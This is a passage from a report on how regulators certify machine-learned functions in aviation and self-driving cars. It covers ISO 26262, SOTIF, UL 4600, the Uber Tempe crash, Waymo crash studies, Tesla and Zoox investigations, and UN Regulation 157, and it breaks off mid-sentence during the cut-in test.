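The clearest American case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is classed as software Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. After more than a year of work, the two agreed in an issue paper on how Collins could show compliance.

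That agreement is narrower than a certificate for an aircraft, and it does not mean that airlines are using the function. Ford told the panel that the function was not new and that the aim was to test the certification path. Using an existing function probably made the work easier, since engineers could compare the network's answers with the old algorithm's, which they could not do for a runway detector because it has no such algorithm.

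Daedalean has attempted something harder, a camera system that warns pilots of small aircraft about other traffic. It applied for approval in December 2021 and planned for Level C certification in 2023. According to Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, the expected date later moved to early 2025. The FAA and EASA have reviewed the system at the same time, and EASA has written a special condition for machine learning in small aeroplanes. In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager then mentioned early 2026 as a possible date for a traffic detection system, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. No approval appears to have been announced since.

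If ED-324 appears on schedule, the general standard may come before any learned function at Level C enters service, so there would be no lag by the measure used for earlier technologies. But the committee is writing without the kind of service experience that helped the FAA improve its special conditions from one Airbus model to the next.

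## Machine-learned perception in cars: ISO 26262, SOTIF and UL 4600

When SAE and EUROCAE formed their AI committee for aviation in 2019, cars that used machine learning to recognise other road users were already on the road. Carmakers had a general safety standard for electronics and software, ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 to deal with equipment that malfunctions. But a learned detector can miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned, and since 2019 standards bodies have published several documents to cover that case.

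### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Engineers take a possible malfunction, imagine it in a particular driving situation, and give it three scores:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it makes up more than a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C0 (practically anyone could cope) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten drivers could avoid harm).

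If none of the scores is zero, their sum gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the most demanding level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose the computer in a self-driving car freezes just as someone steps into the road, so the car does not brake. The impact could kill, so the severity is S3. If people cross in front of the car during a few per cent of its driving time, the exposure is E3. With nobody at the wheel, the controllability is C3. The sum is $3+3+3=9$, or ASIL C. If an attentive driver supervises the car and would brake in time in more than nine cases out of ten, the controllability improves to C2 and the rating falls to ASIL B. This lower rating depends on an assumption about the driver, much as Boeing's assessment of MCAS depended on an assumption about pilots.

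The ASIL rating determines how rigorously engineers must work. For example, ISO 26262 highly recommends that ASIL C software degrade gracefully after an error. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends a second, independent channel running in parallel.

### Methods written for code

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". A frozen computer clearly qualifies as malfunctioning. It is less clear whether the definition covers a detector that runs exactly as built but classifies a person in a dark coat as part of the background. Treating every wrong classification as a malfunction would require a complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian, which nobody can write.

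Salay and colleagues accept that such a specification may be impossible. Engineers can write down a few rules, such as that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, but they have to specify the rest with examples. A set of examples is always incomplete, so engineers cannot trace every hazard to a requirement and then to the software that handles it, although ISO 26262 assumes they can. Still, Salay and colleagues treat a wrong output from a network as a failure like any other. They want a broader definition of a hazard mainly to cover drivers who trust the automation too much and stop paying attention.

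They also went through the 75 software techniques in the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual components, and they sorted them by whether an engineer could use them on a learned component:

| Can engineers use it? | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Testing values at the edge of a range | The tester only needs the inputs and outputs |
| After adapting it | A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the program step by step | Reviewers cannot follow a network's reasoning from its weights |
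| No | A ban on using one variable name for several things | A trained network has no variable names |

About 40% of the techniques fell into the last group. Many of the highly recommended techniques carried over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the standard was least helpful for the most dangerous functions.

Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO state the purpose of each technique, so that engineers could find another way to achieve it. Rushby had made a similar complaint about the aviation guidelines. Salay and colleagues also recommended limiting a network to a set of actions already known to be safe, and running several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data. Running several detectors has the same weakness as N-version programming, because they may all miss a person who is hard to see.

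### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end:

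| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
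| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to continue along its lane. But whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object even though she had been walking steadily across the road.

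Uber's designers had also assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. The system could still predict that a person elsewhere would cross the road, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did here. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. That was probably the more important fix, because a car can avoid something moving into its lane without identifying it.

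The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly it could increase the braking (5 m/s³). Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been just early enough for it to stop in time.

The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. It gave the operator no warning during that second. It was then supposed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. Since it would not, the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown.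 The car hit her at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

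Uber relied on the operator to prevent such a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked the recordings from the camera facing them.

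An attentive operator would probably have had time to react, so the NTSB was right about the immediate cause. But the agency also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber should have expected attention to lapse on a job like this and not treated the operator as a reliable substitute for emergency braking.

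### SOTIF and the scenarios nobody has thought of

SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", is ISO's standard for hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. ISO issued it as a preliminary specification, ISO/PAS 21448, in 2019 and as a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It covers functional insufficiencies, where the designed function is not good enough for the situation, and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

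The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: engineers have tested the scenario and the car copes | Area 2: engineers know the car does not cope |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the car would not cope, and nobody knows |

Engineers try to make areas 2 and 3 as small as they reasonably can. Applied to a car like Uber's, the work might go as follows:

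1. The engineers describe what the car should do and list the harm it could cause if it did this badly, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian.
2. They look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that would expose a weakness. Someone pushing a bicycle could make the classification unstable.
3. They improve the function or restrict its use. They could keep each object's history, or allow the car to operate only where pedestrians have no access.
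4. They test the scenario again. If the car now copes, it moves from area 2 to area 1.
5. They search area 3 with long drives on varied roads, randomised simulations and unusual combinations of conditions. Any danger they find moves to area 2, and they return to step 3.
6. They release the car once the remaining risk meets a criterion they have set and justified, and they keep watching for new dangers in service.

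Uber would not have needed step 5 to find the Tempe scenario, because everyone knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and the city had put up four signs at the site telling pedestrians not to. The scenario belonged in area 2 for engineers who had considered it.

Area 3 is much harder to shrink, and how hard depends on whether the remaining risk comes from a few scenarios or many rarer ones. Suppose a car meets an unsafe scenario once every 10,000 miles on average. If there are only ten such scenarios, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, a test drive of 100,000 miles will reveal about six of them, and fixing those will remove about 63% of the risk. If there are 1,000 scenarios, each occurring once every 10 million miles, the same drive will reveal about ten, and fixing them will remove only 1% of the risk. Engineers would see roughly the same number of dangerous events in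 both cases, and could tell the difference only by noticing whether the same scenarios recurred.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

The American standards organisation UL published UL 4600 in April 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Unlike SOTIF, which sets out a process for finding and reducing risks, UL 4600 leaves the choice of process to the developer, who must write a safety case and have an independent assessor check it.

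Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which are topics the safety case should address and mistakes developers often make. A developer who claims the car detects pedestrians would have to consider, for example, people who use wheelchairs, wear unusual clothes or are partly hidden. If a prompt does not apply, the developer can explain why. The lists make it harder to overlook a known problem, but they cannot include dangers nobody has encountered.

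UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case are still true. Suppose Uber had claimed that its system would repeatedly reclassify a nearby object in no more than one encounter in 10,000. Engineers could have counted such cases in everyday driving, including harmless ones. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, so engineers would probably have discovered long before it if the claim was false.

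### A specification for learned components

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its first safety specification specifically for AI in road vehicles. It adapts the methods of ISO 26262 and SOTIF to learned components. Developers turn a safety requirement for the whole car into measurable properties of the component, such as how often it may miss a pedestrian at 50 metres. They set requirements for the training and test data, assemble an argument that the component is safe enough, and monitor it after release. The approach resembles that of the draft aviation standard, ED-324. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system.

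Like the 2019 version of SOTIF, ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification". ISO can issue one with less agreement than a full standard needs, but must replace or withdraw it within six years. This gives industry early guidance, which aviation's committees did not provide for learned software.

The robotaxi company Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year UL 4600 appeared, so the lag between deployment and a standard was close to zero for driverless cars. The lag was longer for learned components, since Salay and colleagues described machine learning as important in driver assistance in 2017, seven years before ISO/PAS 8800.

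### 275 million miles

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by simply driving the car until the record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far it would have to go. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human fatality rate they used as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the $3/T$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well takes

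$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred on the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles, because the 95% limit after one event is $4.74/T$ instead of $3/T$.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that answering some questions would take hundreds of billions of miles of test driving, and that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Early deployment could help the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall, but crashes by cars that are not yet good enough could turn the public against them.

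### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless fleets have since driven enough to be compared with human drivers on less serious crashes, which are much more common than fatal ones. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared rates for eleven types of crash with human benchmarks based on police reports and mileage data. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later preprint, the greatest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In an earlier peer-reviewed study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano's team found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

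Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used a different method to study 2021 to 2024. Their preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), has not yet passed peer review. It reports 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Kusano's team studied mostly the same miles, and the mileage figure comes from Waymo, so the IIHS study is a useful check on the method but adds little new driving data.

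Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny collisions to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report theirs. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, including the doubtful ones, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

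The result depends heavily on those judgements. Counting all 372 incidents would give Waymo a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but it would compare all of Waymo's incidents, however minor, with only the more serious crashes by people. The two rates would be equal only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 minor incidents, which is hard to believe. Across all companies, police involvement was also reported in only 16% of the crashes they classed as minor, compared with 68% of those they were sure a person would report.

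Other objections limit what the figures mean:

- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating it does not make a car safe.
- Almost half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. An empty car cannot have an injured passenger, so this lowers the rate of injury crashes, though not of crashes overall.
- The difference varies by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 3% more in Austin, where it had driven little.
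- Some types of crash are too rare to compare. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this comes from three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

The choice of human benchmark can matter even more. Waymo's safety data page gives a benchmark for San Francisco of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers use reported crashes from the whole urban area. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark but only 47% lower than the IIHS one. The second comparison understates Waymo's advantage because it mixes two definitions of a crash. Waymo's rate is lower than both benchmarks, so the direction of the result is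 more certain than its size.

The studies provide almost no evidence about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of none, so Waymo's record of no fatal crashes over that distance is weak evidence. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than its human benchmark. The distance is nearly what Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their test requires that nobody die. It also assumes that the car stays the same, and Waymo has kept developing its technology.

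The results also do not apply to other companies, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot show whether a fleet crashes less often. The president of IIHS was suitably careful when he said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

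### Goals without pass marks

A developer can comply with these standards without reaching any particular level of safety. SOTIF lets developers set and justify their own criterion for acceptable risk, and UL 4600 has no pass or fail criteria for the car's performance. Two companies could follow the same standard and accept risks that differ by a factor of ten. Critics can fairly ask what the public can learn from a company's compliance, especially since compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

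Defenders reply that no single number would suit every car and place. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Phoenix had almost twice as many reported crashes per mile as those in San Francisco, so a limit based on one city would be wrong for the other. Developers could also tune their cars to a fixed set of tests. And a strict limit on deaths would be impossible to verify before release, as Kalra and Paddock showed; aviation has had a numerical limit for decades and still cannot verify that software meets it.

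These are good reasons not to rely on one pass mark for overall safety, but they do not rule out minimum tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. A regulator could bar that version from driverless use on public roads without first deciding how safe is safe enough.

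## United States self-certification and driver automation

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a vehicle without federal approval and without following ISO 26262, SOTIF or UL 4600. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government writes safety standards and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the standards and describes its role as investigating when a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

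The Act requires every standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so that a carmaker can run the tests itself and know whether the car passes. If a car doesn't meet a standard, or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, the maker has to recall it. Since 1974, the maker has also had to offer a free remedy. Under the law, poor performance can count as a defect, so NHTSA can act on a functional insufficiency even when no part has failed.

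### What the standards leave out

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags. Standard No. 135, for example, requires a car with cold brakes to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, measured from the point where the test driver presses the pedal.

If software controls the brakes and detects a pedestrian two seconds late, the car travels another 56 metres before it begins to brake. It therefore needs up to 126 metres in total to stop, but it still passes the test. Uber's car had a similar problem in the Tempe crash.

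No federal standard tests how well a car drives itself. When the Act became law, people did all the driving, and the states tested and licensed them. A company can therefore put new driving software into a conventional car, certify the brakes and lamps as usual, and sell it without showing anyone that the software drives safely.

### Autopilot, 2015 to 2024

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as an update to cars that customers already owned. It was a Level 2 system for main roads, so the driver had to supervise it.

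In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. In September 2017, the NTSB, which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, concluded that Autopilot's design had let the driver rely on it too much. It recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find a better way to check a driver's attention than sensing force on the steering wheel.

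Two more drivers died in similar circumstances. In March 2018, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered into a concrete barrier while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone. A year later, another Tesla drove under a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, much as in the first crash. The NTSB repeated its recommendations and criticised NHTSA for not requiring carmakers to build in such safeguards.

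Until 2021, NHTSA learned of crashes involving driver automation mainly from the press, the police or the companies themselves. That June, it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems (Level 3 and above). According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems between June 2025, when the agency narrowed the order, and the end of that year. The agency also reports that, between June 2025 and July 2026, its contacts with companies helped lead to seven investigations and seven recalls.

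The order makes individual problems easier to find, but its data cannot show how safe a system is because companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven. Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes.

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. The investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, more than seven and a half years after the Williston crash. Tesla sent the cars new software with more prominent warnings and more checks that drivers were paying attention.

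The following April, NHTSA opened another inquiry to find out whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and the agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA was right to check, because the danger came from how people behaved when they used the software, and nobody had shown that more warnings would change that behavior enough.

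### Full Self-Driving and poor visibility

Tesla began offering Full Self-Driving to selected customers in October 2020. It handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights, but despite its name it is only a Level 2 system. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, California passed a law in 2022 that effectively bans Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving.

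In October 2024, four crashes prompted NHTSA to investigate how the system performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency begins with a preliminary evaluation to check for a possible defect. If it finds enough evidence that the problem may be real and significant, it moves to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. It took this second step in March 2026.

By then NHTSA was looking at nine crashes. Land Line reports that the software had failed to detect poor visibility or had warned the driver only just before impact. In several cases it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but the agency was not convinced that updates had fixed the problem. The investigation covers 3.2 million cars. Tesla has acknowledged that gaps in its data may have led it to underreport crashes.

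Engineers using SOTIF would call fog and glare "triggering conditions" and could have looked for them before release. American law did not require Tesla to look for them or to show anyone the results.

During this investigation, Tesla announced a driverless taxi service based on the same software, and NHTSA asked about those plans in May 2025 (*Information Request ID PE24031-02*, 2025). In December 2025, the agency requested information for a separate investigation into whether Full Self-Driving obeys traffic signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

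### Taking out the steering wheel

A company needs federal permission if it deliberately builds a car that does not meet a safety standard. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It certified the vehicle itself in 2022, but InsideEVs reports that federal inspectors found several ways the vehicle did not comply. Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but recognised that NHTSA read them differently. In August 2025, the agency closed the matter and let Zoox run demonstrations under conditions set out in a letter, but Zoox could not charge for rides.

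NHTSA granted Zoox a commercial exemption on 31 July 2026, the first for a robotaxi. It lasts two years, allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, lamps and brakes. The legal test was whether following those standards would prevent Zoox from selling or deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a fully compliant one (NHTSA, 2026).

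According to Carrier Management (2026), the conditions include requirements that Zoox report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, keep its remote operators in the United States, and not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. It can also use "operational authorizations" to change where and how the vehicles operate. A company might begin with a few slow vehicles in one district and receive permission for more as its software improves. NHTSA adopted this approach because it found a single set of conditions impractical for a vehicle whose abilities would keep changing.

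The exemption is something like a special condition in aviation, except that the regulator can revise it while the vehicles are in service. Zoox needed the exemption because of its vehicle's missing equipment, but the conditions also let NHTSA supervise how the vehicle drives. If Zoox had put the same software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals, it would not have needed the exemption or been subject to that supervision, even though the software would have been just as likely to hit someone.

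Tesla certified its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, as compliant instead of asking for an exemption. On 3 September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards did not apply to them.

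Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told International Business Times that no reasonable interpretation would make the Cybercab compliant (*NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*). He seems to be right about the brakes, at least. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the requirement that they "shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA had also rejected a similar reading from Zoox. But Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) points out that an audit is not a finding that Tesla broke the law. The audit was still open in late October, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*.

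Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that regulators could take years to resolve such a dispute while Tesla continued to operate. Under type approval, the Cybercab would have stayed off the road until the two sides settled the dispute.

### The rule changes of 2026

NHTSA is rewriting the standards so that vehicles with an automated driving system and no manual controls will no longer need exemptions. Each proposal in the table applies to these vehicles.

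| Proposed | Standard | Present requirement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | No. 102 | A display of the selected gear | No display |
| March | Nos. 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosters and wipers | Neither |
| April | No. 110 | A tyre information label on the driver's side | A label on the left side |
| June | No. 135 | A brake pedal | Electronic braking commands from a system on board |
| October | No. 108 | Manual controls for turn signals, hazard lights and headlamp beams | No manual controls |

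The brake proposal is the most detailed. Testers would measure stopping distance from the moment the driving system transmits its command, instead of from the moment a foot presses the pedal (Mondaq, 2026). The permitted distances would stay the same, so the brakes would have to perform as well as before, but a system that sends its command two seconds late would still pass. A warning light for a brake fault would have to be visible from every seat, because the car has no driver.

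NHTSA announced two sets of lamp changes in October. The first dealt mainly with headlight glare and outdated tests. The second, on 23 October, included the change in the table, along with rules for optional cyan lamps, which would signal that a car was driving itself. According to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, one member of the public warned that drivers who saw the lamps might cut in front of the car, expecting it to give way. Comments on the proposal close in late November, so NHTSA has not yet decided whether to adopt it.

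On 26 June, the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew a proposed programme called AV STEP. The programme would have given companies a new route to exemptions if they accepted more reporting, more public disclosure and reviews by independent assessors. NHTSA's withdrawal notice dates the original proposal to 15 January 2025. Mondaq's date of January 2026 must be wrong, because *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (PolicyRisk, 2025) shows that comments were due by March 2025.

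Carmakers had told NHTSA that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of joining, and the agency concluded that few would take part. They had little reason to join, since any company that kept a steering wheel in its cars could already operate without the programme. A voluntary scheme was therefore likely to miss many unreviewed vehicles. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory.

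In March 2026, NHTSA announced a rulemaking to set a standard for how well a car must drive itself. Hunton (2026) reports that NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather the data. In June, the United States voted for a United Nations regulation that requires a safety case for automated driving, but the regulation would not bind American carmakers unless NHTSA adopted it through its own rulemaking. By autumn 2026, eleven years after Tesla released Autopilot, there was still no federal standard for self-driving performance.

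Congress could change the system more quickly. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised each maker's limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 a year to as many as 100,000, but the Senate never voted on its own version. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) lists more recent options, such as changing the exemption rules or what companies must report, and directing NHTSA to evaluate automated vehicles differently.

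### What the states add

States still decide who may drive on their roads, and some have extended this authority to driving software. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, while the Public Utilities Commission issues permits for paid rides. Zoox has its federal exemption but, according to InsideEVs, still needs approval from both agencies before it can charge passengers in the state.

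A state can also act faster than a recall. In October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging.

But the permits apply only to cars that drive themselves. Full Self-Driving doesn't need one when a customer uses it, because the customer is legally the driver. Other states require much less than California, and companies complain that the rules differ from state to state. Hunton expects NHTSA eventually to replace the state rules with a single national standard.

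### Is it better to let companies go first?

Supporters of self-certification can argue that new rules take a long time to write. Aviation's committee on machine learning has worked since 2019 and still has only a draft. If American carmakers had needed to wait for a finished standard, Waymo could not have built the record that now suggests its cars crash less often than human drivers. NHTSA would also have had to write that standard with little evidence about which requirements mattered. Carmakers can now correct a fault by sending new software to millions of cars, which makes recalls cheaper and faster than they were in 1966.

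The main objection is that other people on the road bear the risk of the experiment without having agreed to it. NHTSA also tends to learn of a defect only after it has caused crashes. The cost then depends on how many cars have the software and how long the regulator takes. If a defect causes $r$ extra deaths per mile, the cars travel $M$ miles a year with the system switched on, and $t$ years pass before the maker fixes it, the expected number of extra deaths is

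$$r \times M \times t.$$

Suppose 3.2 million cars each drive 1,000 miles a year with the system on, and a defect causes one extra death every 100 million miles. The defect would cause 32 deaths a year, the first after about eleven days on average, so evidence would arrive quickly. But if the investigation and recall took 18 months, there would be about 48 deaths, and investigators might struggle to separate them from ordinary crashes without knowing how far the cars had driven. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would average less than one such death in those 18 months.

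The argument for learning from real use is therefore much stronger for small, closely supervised fleets than for software that a company sends to millions of customers at once. American regulation does almost the opposite, placing stricter rules on the small fleet. Zoox has a limit on its number of vehicles, extra reporting duties and conditions that NHTSA can tighten, while Tesla could offer Full Self-Driving nationwide without any of these because its customers' cars still had steering wheels.

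## European type approval of automated driving

Tesla could not have launched Full Self-Driving in Europe the way it did in the United States, because European authorities approve a car before its maker may sell it. Many of the technical rules come from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also has members outside Europe. Under an agreement of 1958, countries adopt common regulations for brakes, lamps, steering and other systems, and recognise one another's approvals. Approval of a new system works roughly like this:

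1. The maker applies to the approval authority of one country, and supplies a description of the system and a sample vehicle.
2. A technical service, often a private testing company such as one of Germany's TÜVs, inspects the documents and tests the vehicle.
3. If the vehicle meets the regulation, the authority approves the type. Each car then carries a letter E in a circle with the number of the country that approved it.
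4. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without repeating the tests.

### Regulation 157 and the waiting driver

UN Regulation 157, dated 24 June 2020, was the first UN regulation for cars that drive themselves in traffic. It took effect on 22 January 2021 and now has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in practice covered only motorway traffic jams, because it was limited to passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic.

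The driver can stop driving but has to stay available to take over. The car must detect at least two signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a demand to take over. It issues the same demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. When it issues the demand, the car switches off any film or game on its own screens, and it must intensify the warnings within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing down with its hazard lights on. A recorder stores each activation, each demand to take over and the reason for the demand, so investigators can later establish whether the person or the system was driving.

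In September 2020, before the regulation had taken effect, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, presumably because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous.

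The German authority approved the first system under the regulation, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it the following May. BMW later received approval for a similar system in its 7 Series. Europe had a general rule before this technology entered service there, so there was no lag.

### The cut-in test

One of the regulation's requirements deals with a slower car that moves into the lane just ahead. Let $v$ be the difference in speed and $d$ the gap between the cars. The time to collision is $d/v$, the time until impact if neither car changes speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if

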